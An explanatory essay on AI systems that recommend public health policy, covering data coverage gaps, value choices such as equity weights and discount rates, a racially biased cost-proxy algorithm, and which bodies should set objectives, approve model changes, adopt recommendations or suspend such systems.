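# Who should decide on health policy recommended by AI, and what oversight committees can check

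## What is an AI system that recommends health policy?

An AI system that recommends health policy, or *recommending system*, uses data about a whole population to estimate the effects of several policies, then proposes one to a government. It might propose an age at which cancer screening starts, a list of districts that should get a new clinic, or an order in which people receive a scarce vaccine. The medical AI that most patients have encountered, such as software that reads a chest X-ray, affects one person at a time, and a doctor can compare its output with the patient in the room. A policy affects millions of people, and its effects may take years to show.

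The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives that humans set. *Foundations & Futures* (Vital Strategies, 2026) quotes that definition and sorts nearly 200 uses of AI in public health, most of them in Africa, into five groups: diagnosis and screening, early warning of outbreaks, public communication, support for frontline health workers, and planning and administration. Only planning and administration comes close to recommending policy.

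There is no public record of an AI system originating a national health policy. Governments have built some parts of such a system and announced most of the others, so ministries can still settle who decides on its recommendations before a complete system exists.

### From data to delivery

A complete system would work in eight steps.

1. Hospitals, insurers, laboratories, warehouses and sometimes personal devices send data to a central store. The Rwanda Ministry of Health, in *New Health Intelligence Center to drive real-time, evidence-based decisions* (2025), describes six layers between the source systems and the user's screen, and most of them do nothing more exotic than clean, hold and check incoming figures.
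2. Software works out which entries concern the same person or place. This is linkage. Kleinstreuer (2025), in *NIH Real World Data Network*, set out how it would run at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): remove identities, give each patient a coded token, match patients across sources, delete duplicates, and convert everything to a common format. A false match merges two people's histories. Reviewers can trace such a fault only if someone has kept the *data lineage*, the record of where each figure came from and what happened to it on the way.
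3. A model predicts what will happen if nothing changes. Abu Dhabi already does this for individuals: Khaleej Times, in *Abu Dhabi uses AI to predict diabetes and cancer risk* (2025), reported that doctors in all the emirate's hospitals and clinics have a risk profile for each patient covering 14 diseases.
4. Simulation estimates what would change if the government acted, option by option. It is harder than prediction. Records of past winters can support a forecast of next winter's flu, but they contain little about a measure that nobody tried, so the modellers have to supply an assumption about its effect, from trials elsewhere or from judgement.
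5. The system ranks the options against an *objective*: the quantity that its designers told it to maximise or minimise, with the weights and limits attached to it. Deaths averted is one candidate. Another is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life in full health, and the two can disagree about whether a dose should go to an 85-year-old or a 30-year-old. Designers may also add an equity weight, which counts a health gain for a disadvantaged group as more than the same gain for others.
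6. An *evidence summary* sets out the data and studies behind the recommendation. The system itself may write most of it. Another hundred pages then cost the writer almost nothing and still cost a reader hours.
7. A minister, a committee or an official accepts, amends or rejects the proposal.
8. Clinics, warehouses and staff carry out the policy, and the results flow back as new data. That loop can mislead. A district that screens more women will record more breast cancer, at least at first, whether or not the disease has become more common.

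### What the data measure, and whom they miss

A health record contains details of the care a person received, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. An insurance claim lists what a provider billed for. Neither includes illness that never reached a clinic, or illness seen at a clinic that still works on paper. The Global Fund's *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* (2026) reports that eBuzima, Rwanda's main electronic record, runs in an estimated 60 percent of health facilities.

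The effect on a recommendation is easy to work out. Take two imaginary districts with 1,000 cases of a disease each. In the first, 90 percent of clinics send electronic records; in the second, 45 percent do. If cases spread evenly across clinics, the system receives 900 from one district and 450 from the other, and a rule that allots medicine by recorded cases sends the better-connected district twice as much. (Rwanda has a partial remedy, since more than 20,000 community health workers also enter data through a system of their own.)

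A store can also hold records for more people than live in the area it covers. Malaffi, the exchange through which Abu Dhabi's hospitals and clinics share records, covers more than 14 million patients, as WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reported in *Department of Health* (2026). The emirate has roughly 4.2 million residents, based on a statement by Apolitical, a network for public servants, that the 800,000 users of a government health app make up about 19 percent of the population. Former residents and visitors probably account for much of the difference. Anyone who computes a disease rate from Malaffi has to decide which patients to include in the denominator, and a committee that sees only the finished rate cannot tell how they chose.

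Wearables measure pulse, movement and sleep continuously outside the clinic, which health records don't, but only for people who own a device, charge it and agree to share the data. In the Milken Institute's *Reimagining Health Care, for Abu Dhabi and Beyond*, Mansoor Al Mansoori, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Department of Health, named Oura rings and WHOOP bands as example sources of the lifestyle data his department combines with genomes and insurance records. Sahatna, the app that gives residents prevention prompts based on their own data, reaches about a fifth of them. In Rwanda, only 34.2 percent of people used the internet in 2023, according to World Bank figures cited by the Global Fund, and the health ministry's list of source systems includes no consumer wearables. Wearable data is most likely to miss people who are poor, very old or very sick, who are often the people a health policy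 is meant to help.

Supply-chain data show what a warehouse holds, what a clinic ordered and what arrived, but not whether patients received it. A vial that reached a clinic may have been thrown away. The data also understate need wherever supplies run out. A clinic that uses 100 doses a week, but has none for two weeks of a four-week month, records 200 doses used. If its next supply were forecast from that record, the clinic would receive half the doses it needs and run out again. Combining data sources helps with this problem. Rwanda is connecting its laboratory systems to the software that tracks reagents, the chemicals used in tests, and an analyst with both sets of data can tell a district with little disease from one that had no reagents to test with.

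Combining data sources helps much less when the same people are missing from all of them. Someone who lives far from a clinic is also more likely to lack a smartwatch and to depend on a dispensary with incomplete stock records. Vital Strategies interviewed health ministries and experts and found that connectivity determines who is visible to public health systems and who remains excluded.

### What governments have built so far

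Abu Dhabi has given the fullest description of an AI system that recommends health policy. In April 2025, TechAfrica News (2025) reported the emirate's plan for AI recommendations "tailored to population, district, and individual levels" and simulations of their future effects. The Population Health Intelligence platform followed that October, with Microsoft as partner. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) described it as a digital twin, a computer model of a real thing that is updated with incoming data, and named obesity and cancer as its first subjects. Policymakers would use it to simulate interventions before paying for them.

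The record exchange, the registries and the individual risk scores exist. Simulation and ranking of policies for the whole emirate were also announced but, by the department's own account, are not yet in routine use. WAM's *Abu Dhabi completes 12 disease registries* (2026) reports that the health department completed the registries in July 2026, and that adding AI to them under the platform's programme was still the "next phase". WAM's *DoH to launch three digital services at GITEX GLOBAL 2026* (2026), published on 6 December, reports that the platform had finished its proof of concept in 2025 and was progressing "towards operational deployment".

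Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from its owner. The department co-wrote the World Economic Forum's *A New Era for Digital Health* (2026), a white paper that presents the emirate as a model. Microsoft and M42, the health company whose subsidiary operates Malaffi, also contributed to the paper, according to WAM's *World Economic Forum paper positions Abu Dhabi as global pioneer* (2026).

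The World Economic Forum white paper contains the closest thing to a claim that a model changed policy. In its foreword, Al Mansoori and the department's undersecretary, Noura Al Ghaithi, wrote that "through predictive modelling we have lowered the breast-cancer screening age". Elsewhere the two have given different ages. Al Mansoori told his Milken Institute audience in May 2026 that the department had found patients under 40 in its own data and had lowered the starting age from 40 to 30 for all women. Al Ghaithi described a move from 50 to 40 in Semafor's *Operating rooms get AI-equipped in the UAE*. Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's undated page *Breast Cancer Awareness* lists the department's recommended starting age for mammograms as 40.

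Perhaps these were separate changes. The emirate's public health centre added breast examinations by a clinician, not mammograms, for women aged 20 to 39, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Public Health Centre expands comprehensive screening programme* credits a "data-driven approach" without mentioning an AI system. The dates don't support the claim either, because the department published its revised *Standard for Breast Cancer Screening & Diagnosis* in July 2025, three months before it unveiled the platform. A model may well have played a part, but finding that women under 40 get breast cancer takes only a table of cases by age. The officials did not name a model in either interview, or say which options it compared or which harms of extra screening it weighed. Even if the claim is otherwise right, the change applied to one emirate, not the whole country.

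Rwanda's National Health Intelligence Center, which opened in April 2025, is the clearest example of combining clinical data with data on money and supplies. It draws on electronic medical records, birth and death registration, health financing, workforce files, emergency services and the national logistics system. At the launch, health minister Sabin Nsanzimana said the government was using real-time data and AI for "disease surveillance, resource allocation, and smart policy-making". However, the ministry's description of the architecture includes only dashboards, reports and charts for people to read as outputs. The Global Fund, which helps pay for Rwanda's disease programmes, confirmed in January 2026 that digital surveillance data flow into the center, and listed predictive analytics and machine learning among future investments. On this evidence, Rwanda has the first two steps of the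 chain and a good way to display the data, but ministers and officials still do the ranking.

The American plan is for a research platform. HHS, the US health department, announced in *NIH, CMS Partner to Advance Understanding of Autism Through Secure Access* (2025) that the NIH would link insurance claims, medical records and wearables data, with autism as the pilot subject. CMS runs Medicare, which mostly covers people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Neither programme covers families with private insurance or none. By September 2025 the NIH had signed an agreement for the data of enrollees with an autism diagnosis, but Kleinstreuer still called the single national network a "vision". The government's health strategy that month used more definite wording, that the NIH "will link" all three sources in one dataset, as quoted in The Independent's *RFK Jr.'s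 latest 'Make America Healthy Again' report calls for more scrutiny*. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, pointed out that the rapid timetable came without study protocols.

The dataset the NIH demonstrably has is smaller and was collected with consent. NIH (2026) reported that by June 2026 its All of Us programme held data on more than 747,000 volunteers and had nearly 482,000 linked health records.

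Seitz and Tahir (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records for Clues*, a story republished by Truthout, that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was seeking identifiable records from the state exchanges through which hospitals share them. Leaders of those exchanges had proposed a system that would give HHS data from 90 percent of the population's medical records by 2028. Maryland's exchange then declined to share more data for vaccine research because its agreements did not allow it, and Indiana's was still undecided. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants the records to look for a link between vaccines and autism, which medical researchers have studied for decades and reject. Kennedy chose this question before any model ran. An official can steer an AI system that recommends policy in the same way, by choosing what it investigates,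 and checking the system's calculations would not reveal this.

### Advising, deciding by default, deciding outright

A system *advises* when people weigh its recommendation and sometimes turn it down, and *decides outright* when its output takes effect without any human step. Some health operations are already close to the second case. Al Mansoori described an AI system that picks the route and hospital for Abu Dhabi's ambulances, and said the 40,000 AI agents in the emirate's medical operations centre "intervene" as well as "suggest". No government is publicly known to have handed population policy to an AI system in this way.

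*Deciding by default* lies between the two. A human has to sign each recommendation, and in practice always does. On paper this looks like advice, because the law names a minister, the minutes record an approval, and nobody has broken a rule. WAM's account of the AI assistant that Abu Dhabi gave its physicians in 2026 includes the usual statement that medical decisions remain the responsibility of physicians. A similar statement about policy would establish who is accountable for a decision, but not whether that person or the AI made it.

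A long run of acceptances may be a sign that a ministry is not reviewing recommendations carefully, but it does not prove this. Suppose that a system is wrong in one recommendation out of twenty, that the errors are independent, and that a ministry accepts sixty recommendations in a row. The chance that all sixty were sound is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 percent, so the ministry probably accepted at least one error. A very good system could produce the same record even under careful review, so an outsider also needs to know which recommendations the ministry sent back, what it changed, and how long anyone spent on the ones it approved.

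### The bodies with a claim to authority

The *ministry* commissions the system, usually sets its objective, and in most countries has the legal power to adopt the policy. The *supplier* is the company that builds or runs the system under contract, and it may be the only party able to rerun the model with a different assumption (England's NHS Federated Data Platform raises the same problem of access). An *expert committee* brings knowledge that ministers lack. It is an *oversight committee* if it sits outside the team running the system and its job is to review the system or its recommendations. A *regulator* sets and enforces rules on medical products, health providers or personal data. The *legislature* writes the law, approves spending and questions ministers. For example, a US senator wrote to Kennedy in September 2025 about privacy and other oversight problems in the NIH pilot (Lujan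 (2025), in *Letter to HHS on Autism Data Science Initiative from Senator Lujan*). A *state auditor* checks afterwards whether public money bought what the government said it would, and normally reports to the legislature.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health owns the Population Health Intelligence platform and also regulates healthcare in the emirate (WAM, *Department of Health*, 2025), so the body that would ordinarily inspect such a system is promoting it. Delegates from the technology suppliers Microsoft, Dell and Huawei attended a workshop the UAE's federal health ministry held to develop its national policy on AI in health (WAM, *MoHAP organises workshop on development of National Policy*, 2026). In the Abu Dhabi department's *Abu Dhabi Opens Its 'Living Lab' to the World* (2026), Al Mansoori invited companies to use the emirate's integrated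 data to assess their own products. A firm that does so has a commercial interest in what a policy system built on those data later recommends.

Two other groups, data holders and the public, have less formal standing. Data holders can refuse to share their data, as Maryland's exchange did. The public supplies the data and lives under the policy, but mostly finds out late. *Smartwatches for Autism Research* (Avula, 2025) describes autistic people, their families and researchers raising the alarm about the NIH platform after the government had announced it.

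### An invented example

In this invented example, a country of 10 million people has a new vaccine but too few doses for everyone. Its health ministry uses an AI system built by a private supplier. The system combines hospital records, data from wearables and warehouse stock records, simulates several ways of sharing out the doses (oldest people first, health workers first, worst-hit districts first, and mixtures of these), ranks them and recommends one.

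The recommendation comes with a 1,200-page evidence summary containing about 6,000 checkable claims. A checkable claim is one that somebody could compare with a source, such as how many people over 70 live in a district, how well the vaccine worked in a cited trial, or how much freezer space a depot has. A wrong headcount in one small district might misplace a few hundred doses. A wrong estimate of how far the vaccine stops people from infecting others could put the young ahead of the old across the whole country. That estimate is a *decisive claim*, meaning that the recommendation would change if it were false, but nobody has marked which of the 6,000 claims are decisive.

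An oversight committee of 12 members has two weeks to review the recommendation. During the review, the doses stay in freezers and people continue to catch the disease. The ministry therefore needs a *default rule*, which determines whether the recommendation takes effect or waits if the committee has not finished in time.

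## Which parts of a recommendation are value choices?

The vaccine example involves a value choice about whether a year of life for an 85-year-old should count as much as a year for a 30-year-old. Two people can agree on every fact in the evidence summary and still disagree about this, and no source could settle it for the oversight committee the way a census could confirm a district's headcount. Before a system can rank policies, someone has to decide whose health counts, how much, over what period and at what cost. If nobody decides deliberately, a programmer makes these choices when setting the defaults.

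In the opinion article *Beyond explainability*, Sona, Sanjith and colleagues (2026) point out that an algorithm's ranking can unfairly put one population first even when it comes with a perfectly clear explanation.

### The objective as a formula

A common objective in health economics is to gain as many QALYs as possible from a limited budget. With equity weights and discounting added, it looks like this:

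> Maximise the sum, over all groups and all years, of w × Q ÷ (1 + r)^t
>
> subject to: total cost ≤ budget

- *Q* is the number of QALYs that a policy gains for one group in one year, compared with leaving things as they are. Predicting it is mostly a factual matter, but not entirely. Ten years in a state of health rated 0.7 make 7 QALYs, and someone has to supply the 0.7.
- *w* is the equity weight for that group. If w is 1 for everybody, all QALYs count equally.
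- *t* is the number of years until the benefit arrives, and *r* is the discount rate, which sets how quickly a benefit loses value as it moves into the future.
- The *groups* are the people whose health counts. Leaving a group out, such as migrants without papers, has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.
- The *years* end at some horizon. If the sum stops after five years, a policy gets no credit for a cancer it prevents in the sixth.
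- *Cost* and *budget* depend on whose money the designers include.

NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, has published its choices for most of these terms. Under its 2026 manual, analysts count health effects on patients and, where relevant, on their carers. They count spending by the NHS and personal social services but leave out lost work. If a treatment for drug misuse also reduces crime, that benefit goes into a separate analysis, by agreement with the health department. A finance ministry might well prefer to include lost work, which would rank treatments that get people back to their jobs higher, and neither method would be a miscalculation.

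NICE also puts a price on health, so that analysts can compare a treatment's benefits with what the same money could do elsewhere. They divide the treatment's cost by a fixed value per QALY and subtract the result from the QALYs gained. At £25,000 per QALY, an imaginary treatment that costs £30 million and gains 1,000 QALYs produces a net loss of 200, because the money could have bought 1,200 elsewhere. At £35,000, the money could have bought about 857, so the treatment produces a net gain of about 143. NICE tells analysts to use both values. The range used to be £20,000 to £30,000, according to a review by the ABPI, the trade body for Britain's drug companies, and NICE had updated its manual for the change by March 2026. Economists can estimate how much health the NHS gives up elsewhere when it pays for a new treatment, so evidence can inform the price, but setting it still involves judgement.

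### How much should a gain for the poorest count?

Suppose the system in the vaccine example compares two options that cost the same. Option A delivers the doses through large hospitals and gains 10,000 QALYs, of which 1,000 go to the poorest fifth of the population. Option B sends mobile teams to poor districts. It gains 8,500 QALYs, but 4,000 of them go to the poorest fifth.

With an equity weight of w for the poorest fifth and 1 for everyone else, A scores 9,000 + 1,000w and B scores 4,500 + 4,000w. A scores higher if w is 1 (10,000 to 8,500), but B scores higher if w is 2 (12,500 to 11,000). They tie at w = 1.5, because B gives the poorest fifth 3,000 more QALYs than A does and everyone else 4,500 fewer, which is 1.5 QALYs lost for each one gained.

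Leaving the weight at 1 is also a value choice, and more data on vaccines would not settle whether it is right. Its defenders can argue that a year of healthy life is worth the same whoever lives it, and that a ministry free to set weights could use them to reward its own supporters. The case for giving poor people a higher weight is that they already tend to have shorter and sicker lives, so a system that ignores this may widen the gap whenever better-off people are cheaper to reach.

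A system that followed NICE's rules would recommend Option A. If there is clear evidence of serious health inequality among the eligible patients, NICE lets companies submit an analysis of how costs and benefits fall across social groups, but the analysis may not weight anyone's gains by their social characteristics. In its *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021), NICE agreed there was "a strong case" for giving more importance to technologies that reduce health inequalities, but declined to introduce such a rule at that time.

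NICE gives extra weight to QALYs for severe illness. ABPI (2022) welcomed this change, saying it would help patients with a wider range of conditions than the older rule for end-of-life treatments. Earlier guidance in NICE's *The reference case* weighted every QALY equally and listed no exceptions, but the 2026 manual allows exceptions "in specific circumstances". NICE has therefore already accepted that some QALYs can count for more than others, but has so far decided that poverty is not a reason to give them extra weight.

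### Benefits that arrive decades later

A QALY gained 30 years from now is worth about 36 percent as much as one gained today at a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, and about 64 percent as much at 1.5 percent.

The choice of discount rate can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a ministry can afford one of two programmes. Faster ambulances would gain 500 QALYs this year. Vaccinating teenagers against a virus that causes cancer would gain 1,000 QALYs, all of them 30 years from now. Those 1,000 QALYs count as 356 today at a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, which favours the ambulances, but as 640 at 1.5 percent, which favours the vaccine. The two programmes are tied at about 2.3 percent.

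NICE's standard discount rate is 3.5 percent a year for both costs and health effects. A committee may consider 1.5 percent only if the patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or near-full health, and the benefits are likely to last for a very long time. A vaccine for healthy teenagers would probably not meet the first condition, so the exception rarely helps prevention, where long delays between spending and benefit are most common.

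NICE committees have seldom used a different rate. By May 2019, twelve pieces of NICE guidance had discussed using one, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. The committees accepted the different rate fully in one case and partly in another.

NICE saw "an evidence-based case" for lowering its standard discount rate to 1.5 percent, in a passage that ABPI quoted in 2022, but kept 3.5 percent because of the wider implications for policy. In *NICE's Discounting Review*, O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2021), who blame industrial interests in their subtitle for obstructing the revision, write that a lower discount rate might also oblige NICE to lower the price it accepts per QALY. A recommending system that uses 3.5 percent because NICE does would therefore inherit a political compromise, even though the number looks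 like a technical setting.

### How a proxy can hide a value choice

An equity weight or a discount rate is visible as a number in a formula, but a value choice is harder to find when designers use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that stands in for what they care about but cannot measure.

In the 2010s, many American health systems used commercial software to pick patients with complex illnesses for programmes that gave them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. They had access to the software's inputs, outputs and objective, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically identified patients for the programme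 if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

The programme was for people with the greatest need for care, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input, and its predictions were accurate, about equally so for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated their need.

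Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients identified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk group |
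|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

All three models predicted reasonably well, so the hospital could not have chosen between them by testing their accuracy. The choice depended on the programme's aims. One aim was to save money, and predicting cost made sense for that aim. The industry also usually judged such models by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries had done with ten widely used products.

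Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 percent. On 25 October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, and told it to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly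 predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed.

A proxy can even cancel a value choice that a minister has made openly. If the system estimates the health gains from Options A and B using clinic records, which capture only half of the gains in the poorest fifth, A scores 9,000 + 500w and B scores 4,500 + 2,000w. The tie then moves from w = 1.5 to w = 3. A minister who sets w at 2 to help the poorest fifth will still get Option A, because the undercount cancels the extra weight and both options score the same as they would if the system used the true figures and counted all QALYs equally.

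When a medical study uses a proxy, such as blood pressure for strokes, NICE looks for good evidence, preferably from several randomised trials, that a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the final outcome. It treats that evidence as specific to the population concerned. An oversight committee could ask for similar evidence on every proxy in a recommending system, for each group of patients. Cost would probably have failed this test as a proxy for need, because it tracked need well overall but differently for Black and White patients. Such a test can establish whether spending follows need, but not whether a programme should aim to meet need or to save money.

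### Can a system learn the values from past decisions or surveys?

Perhaps the weights can be inferred from past decisions instead of picked by hand. If a ministry that knew the effects once chose a plan like Option B over one like Option A, its equity weight must have been above 1.5. Dozens of such decisions would narrow the range further. This method is attractive because the weights would come from choices that accountable people made with real budgets rather than from a consultant's guess.

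The same decision can imply very different values, depending on what the officials believed. Suppose the ministry chose Option A. On the true figures, that choice implies a weight below 1.5. But if advisers had told the minister that B would gain only 2,000 QALYs for the poorest fifth instead of 4,000, the options would have tied at w = 4.5, and a minister with a weight of 3 would also have chosen A. Lobbying or a shortage of nurses could also have led to the same choice.

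Past decisions may also contain the fault that a government wants to correct. The cost data in the Obermeyer study recorded earlier decisions about whom to treat and how much to spend. The New York regulators objected to "relying on historic spending" because it favoured white patients, who had had greater access to care (quoted in Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*).

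Governments also change their minds. A system trained on NICE's decisions under its old price range would tend to reject a treatment at £33,000 per QALY, even though that is within the current range. Rarer questions provide little training data. The twelve cases on discounting are too few for a model to learn when a lower rate is justified, and it could not learn from them that NICE thought the standard rate itself might be wrong.

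Surveys avoid some of these faults because researchers can ask about values directly. NICE already relies on them for one value choice, the rating of different states of health. Patients describe their own health, usually on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and a representative sample of the UK public values each state by choosing between alternatives. A figure such as the 0.7 in the earlier example would come from those choices. But NICE warns that different methods produce different values, and it advises against using a set of values for England published in 2018 for a newer version of the questionnaire.

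Even with a perfect survey, someone must decide how to combine the answers. If 60 percent of respondents want an equity weight of 1 and 40 percent want a weight of 3, the average is 1.8, which favours Option B, but the median is 1, which favours Option A. A survey might also find that most people would count a prisoner's health for less than their own. I suspect most readers would want a government to reject that result, but it would then be applying a value it did not get from the survey.

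Both methods still provide useful evidence. Past decisions can show that a proposed weight contradicts what a ministry usually does, and a survey can indicate that the public would object to it. Somebody with authority, whoever that should be, then has to adopt a specific weight.

### Is it enough to report several weights?

The system could also show its results under several weights and let readers judge. This works well when the same option wins under all of them. If Option B had won at every weight from 1 to 3, committee members who disagreed about fairness could still have agreed on B and spent their two weeks on other questions. When the winner changes, the minister learns that the weight matters but still has to choose a weight.

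Whoever prepares the results also decides what goes into them. If the weights stopped at 1.4, Option A would win every time. The list of options matters too. Suppose that an Option C gains 7,000 QALYs, of which 5,000 go to the poorest fifth:

| Equity weight | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 |
| 1.5 | 10,500 | 10,500 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 12,500 | 12,000 |
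| 3 | 12,000 | 16,500 | 17,000 |

C beats the other two at any weight above 2.5. But if the system shortlisted the best two policies by counting all QALYs equally, it would leave C out. A minister who favoured a weight of 3 would then choose B without knowing that a better policy existed. To prevent this, the system has to search for the best policy again under each weight, which takes more computing than rescoring a list.

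The number of results also grows quickly. Four equity weights, three discount rates, three prices per QALY and two time horizons make 72 combinations, and a committee with two weeks will probably concentrate on whichever one the evidence summary presents as the main case. NICE addresses this with a *reference case*, a standard set of methods that every economic evaluation should include. Analysts can add other versions if they justify them and keep them separate. However, NICE does not accept cost-effectiveness results for groups defined only by social characteristics, even as an alternative. The reference case makes evaluations comparable, but it also gives one set of values an advantage over others.

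A health ministry could use the same arrangement for an AI system that recommends policy, if it fixes the main case and the range of alternatives before the system ranks any options. Otherwise, an official who has seen that Options A and B tie at a weight of 1.5 can get Option B by proposing 1.6.

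## Who should have the final say?

Even if a rule fixes the equity weight before the system ranks any options, somebody must choose the weight. The health minister, who signs the policy, is the obvious candidate, but other people may have settled most of a recommendation before the minister sees it. The minister's signature adds very little if a programmer left the weight at 1, the supplier revised the model and rural clinics never sent their data.

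### Five decisions

Authority over a recommending system consists of at least five decisions, and a government can give each one to a different holder.

- *Setting the objective* includes choosing the weights, the discount rate and the groups whose health counts. It can take months, and it calls for judgement about values more than technical skill.
- *Permitting data uses* means deciding which records the system may read, and for which questions. Maryland's record exchange made a decision of this kind when it declined to share more data for vaccine research.
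- *Approving changes to the model* matters because a change can reverse a recommendation while the objective stays the same. In the vaccine example, the supplier could cause this by revising its estimate of how far the vaccine reduces transmission. Retraining the model on new data could do the same without anyone editing a line of code.
- *Adopting a recommendation* gives it legal force.
- *Suspending the system* means that the ministry stops relying on it, usually because of a suspected fault. This may have to happen within hours.

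Several bodies could share the power to suspend. Suppose that a regulator, an expert body and the ministry each have a 70 percent chance of noticing a serious fault and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in any year, all independently. If any one of them can suspend the system, they will stop a faulty one 97 percent of the time, but they will also halt a sound one in about 14 percent of years. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of stopping a faulty system falls to 34 percent. (Real bodies would often read the same documents and miss the same faults, so the gain from having three would be smaller.)

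The better rule depends on what happens during a suspension. If the ministry can fall back on a simple plan, such as vaccinating the oldest people first, a false alarm does little harm and any of the three should be able to order a suspension. If the doses would stay in freezers, a false alarm could also lead to deaths.

### An elected minister

The main argument for giving a minister authority is that voters can remove the minister's government. Ministers also have powers that advisers lack. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, 2026) describes how elected officials in the United States take over large health emergencies from public health experts, sometimes because they will take the blame for the outcome and sometimes because only they can act. A state governor, for example, can declare an emergency, move money and suspend laws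 that get in the way.

Campbell and colleagues also point out that many of these officials have no formal training in public health. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) quotes the private notes of Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who wrote in June 2020 that Boris Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". A minister choosing between vaccine plans would need to understand that distinction, because a measure that halves a risk might prevent one death in ten people or one in a million.

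Value choices are hard to separate from technical ones for a minister who misunderstands the material. This weakens the argument that ministers need only make the value choices and can have advisers explain the rest. According to Hallett, ministers failed to grasp the difference between a forecast and a scenario. A scenario, like a simulation of policy options, works out what would happen under stated assumptions. A minister who takes one for a forecast may reject a good policy because its assumptions look pessimistic, or blame the modellers when events turn out differently. Hallett recommends a short training module on scientific and modelling concepts for decision-makers.

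Elections are also a crude way to hold ministers to account for an equity weight. Voters judge a government on everything at once, and the benefits of vaccinating teenagers against a cancer-causing virus come six or seven elections later. Defenders of ministerial control can answer that a legislature questions ministers between elections, and that the public has even less control over an expert or a company.

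A minister who controls all five decisions and wants Option B can ask for changes to the model until it recommends B, then present the result as independent advice. There is therefore a good case for letting a minister set the objective and adopt recommendations, because somebody has to answer for the choice of values, but a poor one for letting the minister approve changes to the model.

### An independent expert body

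Experts can understand the model, don't face re-election and can apply the same method under successive governments. But their independence depends on who appoints them. In 2025, for example, the US health secretary replaced the whole federal vaccine committee.

Some people would go further and argue that experts should rule because they are more likely to be right. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, reconstructs this argument from the work of the philosopher David Estlund, who set it out in order to reject it:

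1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produced them, and we should judge public decision-making by its outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about what those better outcomes are.
3. If such people exist, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in this group.

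In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund disputes the third premise, arguing that being right does not give someone authority over others. A passenger may know the way better than the driver without having any right to take the wheel. He holds that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. The experts chosen might also share biases that nobody has yet identified.

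Estlund's argument is weakest where it relies on the word "reasonable". If the word covers too many objections, somebody can reasonably object to any arrangement, including majority rule, but if it covers too few, a government could dismiss people who object to expert rule as unreasonable. Estlund answers that majority rule needs less justification because it does not rank some citizens above others, but he also requires democratic procedures to do better than chance.

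A system that recommends policy also creates a problem for the first two premises. There is a correct answer to how far a vaccine reduces transmission, and virologists are more likely than ministers to know it. But philosophers dispute whether there is a correct equity weight, and nobody has a track record of finding it. Expertise therefore supports a claim to authority over the model much better than a claim to authority over the objective.

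Jason Brennan defends rule by the knowledgeable in *Against Democracy* (2016). His first premise is that people have a right to competent decision-makers when high-stakes decisions are imposed on them. For example, we would not accept a murder verdict from jurors who had ignored the evidence. His second premise is that most voters know little about politics and reason about it badly. He concludes that we should prefer a system that gives more power to better-informed people if it produces better results.

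The weakest step is inferring that a particular group is competent because most people are ignorant. Someone has to write the test that identifies the competent, and the people who pass would probably be richer and better educated than those who fail. Brennan replies that a government could correct for this statistically by estimating how each social group would vote if it were better informed. That would require another model, with its own disputed assumptions.

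One of Brennan's proposals is a council of knowledgeable people who could veto laws but not make them. An expert body that could suspend an AI system that recommends policy, but not adopt a policy in its place, would have roughly the same kind of authority. This avoids part of the difficulty because the body could not impose its own equity weight on the country, though it could still do harm by blocking a good policy.

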